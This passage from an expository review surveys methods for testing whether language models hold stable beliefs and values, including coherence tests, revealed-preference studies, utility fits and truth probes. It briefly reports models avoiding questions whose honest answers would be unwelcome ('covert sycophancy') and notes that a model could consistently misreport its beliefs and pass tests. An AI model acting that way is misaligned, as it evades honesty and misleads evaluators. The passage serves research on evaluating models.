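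Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on about four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They took pairs of cases on which a model had answered differently and scored the predictions by the share of pairs they put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

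The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. A higher *z* still made them more likely to say yes, but the relationship was loose, whereas the most capable models switched from no to yes at a nearly definite threshold. Adding a second latent number or using more flexible curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions for any group of prompts.

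One number could predict a model's answers quite well even if the model never estimated a probability. The 16 prompts share the same facts, so a model that only reacted to age and high blood pressure might say yes more often about older patients on every prompt. Smolin and Wilder ran a further test that makes this explanation less plausible. They fitted a version of the formula on two of the three matched forms, such as thresholds and bets, and used it to predict answers to the third. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but got significantly worse for weaker ones. A habit of reacting to age wouldn't be enough for a model to work out how a bet at 19 to 1 compares with a threshold of 5 per cent, or how to vote in Werewolf.

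### How much one stated probability reveals

Asking 16 questions about every case takes a lot of compute, so Smolin and Wilder checked how much they could learn from the numerical probability alone. For the best models, it gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance they got from using all the other answers, but for weak models it gave much less. Asking for a probability therefore works well with a strong model and a factual question.

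They also compared the threshold in each instruction with the value of *z* at which a model switched from no to yes. A model that follows instructions perfectly should switch at 0.20 when told to act at 20 per cent, or when offered the equivalent bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to doing this. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the form of the problem, and often needed a higher probability before they would accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a dislike of risk could explain it.

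This could also explain Model B's answers. The model could have one steady degree of support for assisted dying but a higher tipping point for the three odd wordings, so that it always says no to those three and yes to the other seven. But if each wording can have its own tipping point, this explanation fits any pattern of ten answers to a single question. The explanation is informative only if the same tipping points also predict Model B's answers about other cases.

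### Beliefs that form during reasoning

All 16 prompts included an instruction to reason before answering. A capable model could estimate the probability from scratch each time and compare it with the threshold. Its answers would be consistent because it kept reaching similar estimates, even if it held no estimate before it began reasoning.

Smolin and Wilder studied this with a branching experiment that builds on the resampling method of Macar and colleagues. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases per domain. For each case, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without having to settle on a number. The researchers then sampled five separate probabilities from the end of each piece, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

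About half the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case lay between different pieces of reasoning, and the rest arose after the reasoning had ended. If the reasoning had made no difference, probabilities that followed the same piece of reasoning would have varied as much as those that followed different pieces.

In a second version, the researchers put all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece generally predicted other answers after the same piece better than answers after a different piece, though predictions across pieces usually still beat chance. Copies of a model therefore tend to start with similar beliefs and move apart as they reason. This gives some support for treating the conversation instance as the holder of a belief, at least once it has reasoned, but does not rule out a shared tendency in the weights. The result comes from only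 two models, and a piece of reasoning that ends with "fairly unlikely" partly determines the number that follows.

Researchers could do the same with Model A. Suppose it reasons before answering, and reaches a credence of 0.9 on seven runs in ten and 0.2 on the other three. No single run has a credence of 0.7. If the researchers kept each piece of reasoning and sampled ten final answers from it, the answers would be mostly yes after some pieces and mostly no after others. If every piece instead led to about seven yeses in ten, the variation would come from sampling the final answer.

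### Probabilities that do not add up

Other studies check whether a model's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. One method uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone should accept given their stated probabilities but that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a person says an event has a 0.6 probability of happening and a 0.5 probability of not happening. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.10 and get back $1 either way.

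In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. They asked for related probabilities both in separate chats and all together in one chat. They regard coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement.

The branching experiment suggests why separate chats are a harder test of coherence than a single chat. If one run gives an event a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, the second run will also give 0.5 to the event not happening. The first run's probability that the event happens and the second run's probability that it doesn't then add up to 1.1, even though each run is coherent by itself. Within one chat, the model's earlier numbers are in its context, so it can make later ones fit. Coherence in one chat is therefore evidence about that conversation instance, while coherence across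 separate chats would be evidence that all instances share one belief.

Even answers that fit together in one chat may not come from a stable state. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a game of twenty questions in which a model had to secretly choose a target and keep to it while answering yes or no. The models struggled to do this, and the target drifted between turns. A model can change its target without contradicting its earlier answers, because several targets may fit them.

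How coherent a model's probabilities look also depends on how researchers measure them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B gave to a statement and to its negation added up to 1. The sum was off by 0.12 when the model stated the probabilities in words, and by 0.29 when the researchers took them from the odds of the first token. The weights were the same, so part of the incoherence comes from the method of measurement.

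People break these rules as well. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that earlier models broke them in ways that resembled human errors. Such incoherence is better treated as a limit on how precisely a belief can be stated than as proof that there is none. Someone whose answers imply probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6 has a rough belief, and reporting it as 0.55 would be too exact.

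### Changing a belief when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move a belief. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated this rule when they answered without reasoning, but that reasoning removed most of the discrepancy. Models with tools for running code could also approximate answers that have no exact formula. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that, among models that had only been pretrained, larger and more capable ones followed the rule more closely.

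Bayesian updating isn't always best in practice. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to take in evidence and measures how far each departs from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. An exact calculation carries the error in those assumptions into the answer, while a rule of thumb may partly correct it. A model that departs from Bayes' rule may therefore be responding sensibly to evidence, but it is then harder to say which of its stated probabilities is its belief.

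### When decisions do not match stated beliefs

A model may state a coherent probability and then make decisions that don't reflect it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions. The derivation assumes nothing about which outcomes the model prefers.

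The first condition, *sufficiency*, is that a model's decisions should contain no information about the patient's illness beyond the probability it states. The condition fails if, among patients given a 20 per cent chance of heart disease, those the model diagnoses with it turn out to be ill more often than the others. The second condition, *monotonicity*, is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

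The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for those models, and by 15 per cent for Llama. Only one combination clearly violated monotonicity.

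A model can fail the sufficiency test without withholding anything. If separate runs reach slightly different probabilities, the stated number is a noisy measurement of the model's usual belief, and a decision from another run is a second measurement. The decision can therefore add information, just as a second thermometer reading can improve a weather forecast. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief from all 16 answers and found little further information in the decisions of capable models, which fits this explanation. Their models, tasks and measure were different, though, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

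Yamin and colleagues show that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour on those cases is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent with the stated belief. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds the belief, because a model capable of misreporting its beliefs consistently could also pass.

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report results that look much worse. They asked seven models, all now old, for the probability of future events and then had them bet on the same events at real market prices. At most 79 per cent of any model's bets were on the side that its own probability favoured, and GPT-4o was among the models that bet against that side more often than not.

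Some of these failures may be mistakes about betting. If a model thinks an event is 60 per cent likely and the market price implies 80 per cent, it should bet against the event, because a bet on it is overpriced. A model that always backs the likelier outcome will get this wrong even if it does believe the event is 60 per cent likely. Pal and colleagues first checked the models on a fair coin, and all but one bet on the correct side. But a fair coin has no likelier side, so the check couldn't catch this mistake. Deference to the market is a weaker explanation, because a model that moves its estimate partway toward the market price should bet less, not switch sides.

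Pal and colleagues also tested whether models searched for an answer when unsure of their own, and whether they gave up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones when a user objected. Most did so to a moderate degree. Across all three experiments, models whose confidence matched their accuracy were only slightly more likely than others to act on that confidence (an average correlation of 0.17). So an auditor can't assume that a model with accurate probabilities acts on them.

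More favourable evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which had models decide whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. Whether decisions follow stated beliefs seems to depend a good deal on the model and on how unfamiliar the decision is. A stated belief therefore needs checking against the model's decisions in the setting where someone intends to rely on it.

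### Answering the same question again and again

A rational person's expected future credence equals their present one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. For example, someone who knows today that they will be more confident tomorrow, whatever they learn in the meantime, should already be more confident today. Checking for this property is one way to test coherence without requiring a decision or a correct answer.

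Falck and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violated this condition in artificial tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied it to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question over and over in one sequence, with its earlier answers still in view. If *θ_n* is the model's set of probabilities for the next answer after it has given *n* answers, *A*₁ to *A_n*, the condition is

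$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \ldots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

Suppose a model has a 0.70 chance of saying yes. If a first yes would raise the chance that the next answer is yes to 0.75, a first no has to lower it to about 0.58, because 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.58 is about 0.70. The chance can change after each answer, but the average of its possible new values, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal its current value.

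In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers reduced the drift by drawing a few *seed answers* from the model in the usual way, one at a time, and placing them in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones also helped.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model already has a coherent belief but can't access it immediately. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Llama answered 78 per cent of a set of commonsense questions correctly when asked directly. When the researchers used its long run of repeated answers instead, accuracy was 50 per cent without seed answers and 78 per cent with five. The state the model settled into therefore depended on how the sequence began. A long run of answers may create a stable state that wasn't there before.

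The condition is also easy to meet. A model that ignored its earlier answers and said yes with a probability of 0.7 every time would satisfy it, whether it had a credence of 0.7 or only a habit of answering that way. Failing the test is more informative, because if Model A's average chance of a yes climbed from 0.7 to 0.9 over repeated answers, 0.7 would not describe a settled state.

### Questions that may have no fact to find

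Most of these tests use questions that have a correct answer. A blood test can show whether a patient has kidney disease, and a game of Werewolf ends with everyone's role known. Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test can't run without true outcomes. Smolin and Wilder didn't need the true answers to fit their formula, but their prompts made sense only because true answers exist. Nobody can settle a bet on whether assisted dying should be legal, and it isn't clear what a false negative would be for that question.

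The tests do apply to factual beliefs relevant to the moral question, such as whether a safeguard would prevent pressure from relatives. But two people can agree on all such facts and still disagree about the law.

A version of the test for the moral question would need many cases instead of one. Researchers could write several hundred descriptions of patients and draft laws that differ in how long the patient has to live, how firmly they have asked to die, and what checks the law requires. For each case, the model might rate the request, vote on the bill, advise an ethics committee and edit a leaflet, with some prompts reversed so that a supporter would have to say no. The latent number would be the model's degree of support. As before, more support would have to make every favourable answer more likely, and the number inferred from some tasks would have to predict the answers to the others.

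The scale of that number would be arbitrary, since there would be no stated probability to set it. A value of 0.7 would only rank a case between those the model supports more and those it supports less, and would not mean a 70 per cent chance of being right.

Researchers would have to separate a model's factual beliefs from its values. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different preferences can explain the same choice if the beliefs behind it differ. A model that votes against a bill may think the safeguards will fail, or it may give little weight to patients' control over their own deaths. Researchers could state the relevant facts in the case descriptions or ask the model about them separately.

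Some coherence checks would carry over to moral judgments. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test of whether any single set of probabilities could produce all the ones a model states. The test is based on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The paper recommends keeping the model in one role throughout, since different roles needn't agree. Moral judgments also have logical links, even if they have no probabilities. For example, a model that supports assisted dying for every competent adult with a terminal illness is committed to supporting it for any particular one.

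The test should also allow for rival explanations. Researchers could vary the asker and add a second latent number for what the asker seems to want. A second number didn't improve the predictions in Smolin and Wilder's factual domains, but it should improve them a great deal for Model C.

Suppose Model A says yes 95 times in 100 when a dying patient has asked repeatedly, and 20 times in 100 when the request is recent and a relative stands to inherit. Then a single degree of support, close to the tipping point on the original question, explains its answers well. If it instead says yes 70 times in 100 in every case, even when the patient never asked to die, it has only a general tendency to say yes.

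## Testing whether stated values guide choices

Researchers have to test for a value by looking at how a person or model ranks options, because a value can't be checked against a blood test the way a belief about a patient's kidneys can. Someone who values patients' control over their own deaths should prefer a law that gives patients more of it, other things being equal. They should be willing to give something up for it, and it should affect what they do as well as what they say. A model that agrees 100 times out of 100 that patients' control matters has shown none of this, since almost anyone would agree, including people who disagree about what to sacrifice for it.

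### From choices to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed the models two at a time. The model had to choose the outcome it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers collected ten answers for each order of each pair.

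They then fitted a *random-utility model*, a formula for choices that vary. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, which fluctuates around an average from one occasion to the next. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues used a version in which the fluctuations follow a bell curve. If outcome *x* has average utility *μ_x* and variance *σ_x*², the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

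$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function Φ turns a gap between averages into a probability. It gives 0.5 for no gap, 0.84 for a gap of 1, and nearly 1 for a gap of 3.

Suppose a model compares three policies: more hospice places, legal assisted dying, and no change. For simplicity, let the square root in the formula equal 1 for every pair. The model chooses hospices over legalisation 70 times in 100, and legalisation over no change 70 times in 100. The formula then places hospices about 0.52 above legalisation and legalisation about 0.52 above no change, so hospices are about 1.05 above no change. It therefore predicts that the model will choose hospices over no change 85 times in 100. If the model does, one ranking explains all three frequencies, even though the answers to each pair conflict.

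Suppose instead that the model chooses no change over hospices 70 times in 100. Its preferences now form a *cycle*, in which hospices beat legalisation, legalisation beats no change, and no change beats hospices. No set of average utilities can reproduce this, because each policy would need a higher average utility than itself. With equal variances, the formula's best fit gives all three policies the same utility.

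| Pair | One noisy ranking | A cycle | Best fit to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospices over legalisation | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Legalisation over no change | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Hospices over no change | 85% | 30% | 50% |

Detecting a real cycle requires asking about each pair repeatedly. With only one answer per pair, the model with a consistent ranking would still appear to have a cycle about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a model that chose at random.

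Pooled answers can also form a cycle even when each run's choices are consistent. Suppose a third of a model's runs rank the policies hospices, legalisation, no change. Another third rank them legalisation, no change, hospices, and the rest rank them no change, hospices, legalisation. No run contains a cycle, but across all the runs hospices beat legalisation, legalisation beats no change, and no change beats hospices, each by two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this old result about voting to language models, and recommends fitting several hidden rankings instead of one. Model C could produce such a cycle if it ranked the policies differently for different askers.

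### What the fitted utilities show

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same formula to coin tosses, its accuracy was only 50.3 per cent. The utilities generally predicted the preferences of more capable models more accurately, and in the largest models the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

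These figures partly reflect how different the outcomes were. The researchers drew the test pairs at random from a list that included both asteroids and kayaks, and any model that understands the descriptions should rank many of those pairs the same way every time. Consistency on those pairs shows that the model can tell good outcomes from bad ones, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could consistently rank two similar bills on assisted dying.

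Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities changed with the wording of the prompt. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they stayed similar across seven languages, typing errors, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated computer code. The obvious outcomes would contribute to this similarity too, since preferring a kayak to an asteroid doesn't depend on the language of the question.

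Their analysis of human lives involved closer comparisons. They fitted a curve for each country, in which *N* is the number of lives saved:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

They used these curves to work out how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A weak preference can produce this rate, even though it sounds like a strong conviction. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries and the variances are as in the hospice example. Saving ten times as many lives then adds only 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, to the utility. With a ten-to-one exchange rate, the model would therefore choose the Japanese life 68 times in 100 when one life is at stake in each country. To interpret such a rate, readers need to know how much the number of lives affects the model's choices.

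### Letting the model decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on forcing it to choose. When asked about lives in the same 11 countries, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

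Even if a formula summarises the forced choices accurately, they are poor evidence that GPT-4o values lives unequally, since it did not make them when it could give a neutral answer. The neutral answers don't prove that it values lives equally either, because post-training may have made "no preference" the standard reply to such questions, whatever the model would do in practice. Mazeika and colleagues themselves noted that a model might deny having a preference if asked outright.

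A better test would offer the model a choice between saving one Japanese life and saving five American lives, with "no preference" still available. A model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the one, whereas a model that valued lives equally would save the five.

*Utility Engineering* defends forced choice against a related objection, that models sometimes pick the same letter even when the options are swapped. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that answering "A" in both orders is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices better.

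This is a good reply about the car, but it doesn't answer the objection about lives, because averaging cancels a habit of choosing one letter, but not a steady tendency to choose one country. The reply also doesn't explain why that tendency disappeared once GPT-4o could say "no preference".

Khan and colleagues found similar problems in surveys of cultural values. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options or whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A model's answers could therefore appear to match one country's values because of how the questionnaire was laid out.

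Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct test, in which models rated pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking models to give a reason first significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach, although people in those roles might reasonably look for different things in a letter. They say that evaluations of cultural values are often unreliable but not fundamentally invalid, and that preferences may be stable in narrower settings.

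### Improving an option by degrees

A model's preferences can form few cycles among very different outcomes and still be inconsistent when the differences are small. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by gradually improving one option. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A. If it also prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

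The researchers took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had a language model write seven versions of each, from worst to best. One of these "ladders" runs from a faint flicker of contentment lasting ten minutes to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every step with the same 30 outside outcomes, 20 times each. A higher step should beat an outside outcome at least as often as a lower step does.

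When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with an outside outcome, the win rate rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder in only 59.5 per cent of cases. *Incoherent Values?* gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between a person's happiness and saving an alligator. At two points on the ladder, making the person happier made the model less likely to choose the happiness. Disagreement about which step is better can't explain most of these failures, because the models usually ranked the steps correctly.

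The figure of 59.5 per cent makes the models look less orderly than they are, because one small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, where a tiny shift in the odds can reverse every answer to a prompt. On about 95 per cent of the ladders, a step's height still helped to predict choices left out of the analysis.

A high score doesn't always mean that a model responds sensibly to improvements, either. A model that chose the alligator every time, no matter how happy the person was, would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on scored highest, at 80.1 per cent, but its average win rate hardly changed from one end of the ladder to the other.

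Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more coherent. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1 per cent. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5 to 70.7. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that coherence is worst on contested subjects, such as religion and personal freedom. This is plausible, but they used only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

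This criticism does not dispute the choices recorded in *Utility Engineering*, but it weakens the case for the model fitted to them. A single set of utilities can predict choices between very different outcomes but fail when the options differ only slightly, as rival policies often do. Ajayi and colleagues go further and say that the language models show regularities inherited from their training data, not coherent values. Their results do not require that conclusion, because a model could have real preferences that are too coarse to rank similar options consistently, just as someone who values good wine may rank two similar bottles inconsistently.

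### When models have to act on their choices

All of these choices were hypothetical, so even a perfectly coherent ranking might describe only how a model answers questionnaires. The ranking should be called "values" only if it also guides the model's behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues partly tested whether stated values guide choices by asking open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. That is better than guessing among many paintings, but the models were only saying what they would do. Behaviour in a task can differ much more from a stated view. In Gan and colleagues' pilot, models rejected stereotypes when asked directly but usually followed them in stories.

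In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models could do a shorter or longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger for more capable models.

In another experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and chose which question in each pair to answer. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a question affected the choice and reported the effects on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. A question that a model could answer very helpfully gained 204 points, meaning it would be chosen over an otherwise similar question about 76 per cent of the time. A question whose honest answer would probably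 be unwelcome lost 310 points and would be chosen only about 14 per cent of the time.

The first result fits the helpfulness that developers train models to show. The second fits less well with honesty, and Wang and colleagues call it *covert sycophancy*, though avoiding a question is different from answering it dishonestly. For example, a doctor can value honesty and still prefer that a colleague deliver bad news.

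Cycles became rarer in more capable models, as they did in *Utility Engineering*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ladder results, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles among three options drawn at random, a much easier test than ranking small improvements consistently.

Wang and colleagues cite two studies that directly compared models' stated values with their behaviour. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. In the study by Huang and colleagues (2026), different models stated nearly identical values but often did not behave accordingly.

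*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of such a gap depends on the way researchers ask. Forcing a model to choose can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model has a preference in 40 of 100 pairs and always acts on it, but is indifferent in the other 60. If it has to choose in those pairs too, its statement and its action will match by chance in about 30 of them. The researchers would report about 70 matches in 100, a gap of about 30 per cent, although the model acted on every preference it had. Allowing it to say "no preference" would remove the gap.

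A model may also fail to take a relevant value into account. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, first on their own and then with the values behind each action named. Larger models generally changed their decisions less when the values were named. Post-training usually reduced these changes too, though not in Llama 3 8B. If naming a value changes a decision, the model can use that value but may not do so unless it is named.

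### Absent, weak or outweighed

Suppose a model rates patients' control over their own deaths as very important, then advises a hospital ethics committee to refuse a dying patient's request. That advice alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the value, gives it little weight, or gives it great weight but gives even more to protecting patients from pressure.

Researchers can separate them by varying how firmly the patient asks and whether a relative stands to inherit, while keeping everything else the same. The table gives made-up figures for how often three models might advise the committee to approve the request.

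| Patient's control over death | Firm request, no heir | Hesitant request, no heir | Firm request, heir | Hesitant request, heir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak value | 65% | 55% | 12% | 8% |
| Strong value, often outweighed | 95% | 30% | 20% | 1% |

If the researchers tested only firm requests with an heir, the three models would look much alike because all would usually advise refusal. Without an heir, the firmness of the request makes no difference to the first model's advice, a small difference to the second's and a large difference to the third's. The third model's statement about patients' control is therefore accurate, even though it usually advises refusal when there is an heir.

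The first model's statement doesn't help predict this kind of advice, but it might help predict other behaviour, such as how the model edits a leaflet for patients. The researchers should therefore test the model on several tasks before concluding that it lacks the value.

A mismatch can also come from a factual belief or an instruction rather than from the model's values. For example, the model may believe that a hesitant patient is likely to recover the will to live, so the case descriptions should state the prognosis. Or a hospital's system prompt may tell the model to refuse whenever a relative could inherit. Researchers can check whether that instruction caused the mismatch by removing it and asking again.

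## Looking for the view inside the network

Different internal states can produce the same answers. Model B says no to three of the ten wordings of the question about assisted dying. The network might be in the same state for all ten, with something later in the computation turning that state into a no for three of them. Or the state itself might change with the wording. Even a model that says yes 100 times out of 100 might only have learned to begin its replies with "Yes". Researchers can try to tell such cases apart by inspecting the network's activity, which is the evidence representationalists want. This requires access to the weights, so the experiments below mostly use open models.

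### Training a probe and checking it

A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that receives one layer's activity for a single token, without the text, and tries to work out some property of the text from it. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the network's activity as a list of numbers, *w* gives each number a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity lies along it.

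To train a truth probe, researchers run thousands of statements through the model, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They record the activity at the end of each statement, because activity at earlier words can't reflect the words that come after them. Then they adjust *w* and *b* until the probe's outputs match the known answers, and test it on statements about a different subject.

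Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell got good results this way in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of science statements correctly after training on other subjects. But on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53 to 60 per cent.

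The probes had apparently learned something that merely accompanied truth in the training statements. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand can make the same mistake by learning to recognise grass instead of cows. More varied training statements would help with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a more basic problem would remain. Researchers can train only on statements whose truth nobody disputes, and almost all of those are also widely believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe could be tracking any of these properties instead of truth.

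An auditor would want to use the probe on contested questions, where what a model represents as true can differ from what it represents as acceptable to say. If a probe trained on facts about cities gives a high reading for "assisted dying should be legal", the reading could reflect either one. A probe with two outcomes also has the weakness of a forced choice, since it must place the sentence on one side or the other. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

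### Contrast-consistent search

An influential early method did without known answers altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on logic instead, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to assign the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimised this loss over *n* questions:

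$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1-p_i^+-p_i^-)^2 + \min(p_i^+,p_i^-)^2\right]$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could satisfy the first by giving 0.5 every time. The researchers also subtracted the average activity of all the "Yes" versions from that of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe wouldn't simply detect which word came last.

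*Contrast-consistent search* answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs after a correction for favouring one answer. Its accuracy also varied about half as much from one prompt to another. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy didn't fall. These results suggest that a model can have a stable internal state even when its answers vary.

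Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on simple statements and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only between 50 and 57 per cent. At two of the three layers they tested, the probe had detected negation, giving nearly every ordinary statement a value close to 1 and nearly every negated one a value close to 0. Better preparation of the data might prevent this, but many other properties satisfy the same logic. For instance, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" need not be knowledge.

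The loss also makes the probe useless for measuring credence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001, so training pushes the probe toward certainty however unsure the model is, and it could never show that Model A is 70 per cent sure. Probes trained on known answers have a subtler version of the problem, because they can be accurate without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. His nephew can forecast well by reversing everything he says, but the forecasts aren't what the uncle believes.

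### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four criteria, each of which an internal state should meet to some degree to count as belief-like.

| Criterion | What it requires | What varying answers might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the truth | Little, because contested questions can't be part of this test |
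| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and survive rephrasing | If the readings vary with the wording too, this criterion fails |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | The method may not carry over to the contested subject |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | If the readings stay the same, something else is changing the answers |

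Variation due to wording mainly casts doubt on coherence and use. If the reading for Model B changes with its answers, the state isn't coherent. If the reading stays the same across all ten wordings, the state is coherent but doesn't determine the model's answer on its own, so the evidence for use is weaker. The model might still use the state alongside something else, such as a strong reaction to the word "killing". If Model A answers in one word, its variation doesn't cast doubt on either criterion, because it comes only from the random draw.

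Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the state and watching the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" is pushed toward false, its advice should get worse. It is much less obvious what would count as worse advice if the state represented an opinion about assisted dying.

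Accuracy is even harder to establish. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" from the test because nobody can check whether the readings are right. An auditor would have to validate a probe on settled facts and rely on uniformity to extend the result to moral questions. That is a large extrapolation, given that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found signs that the direction for truth can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

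### Readings that flip during a conversation

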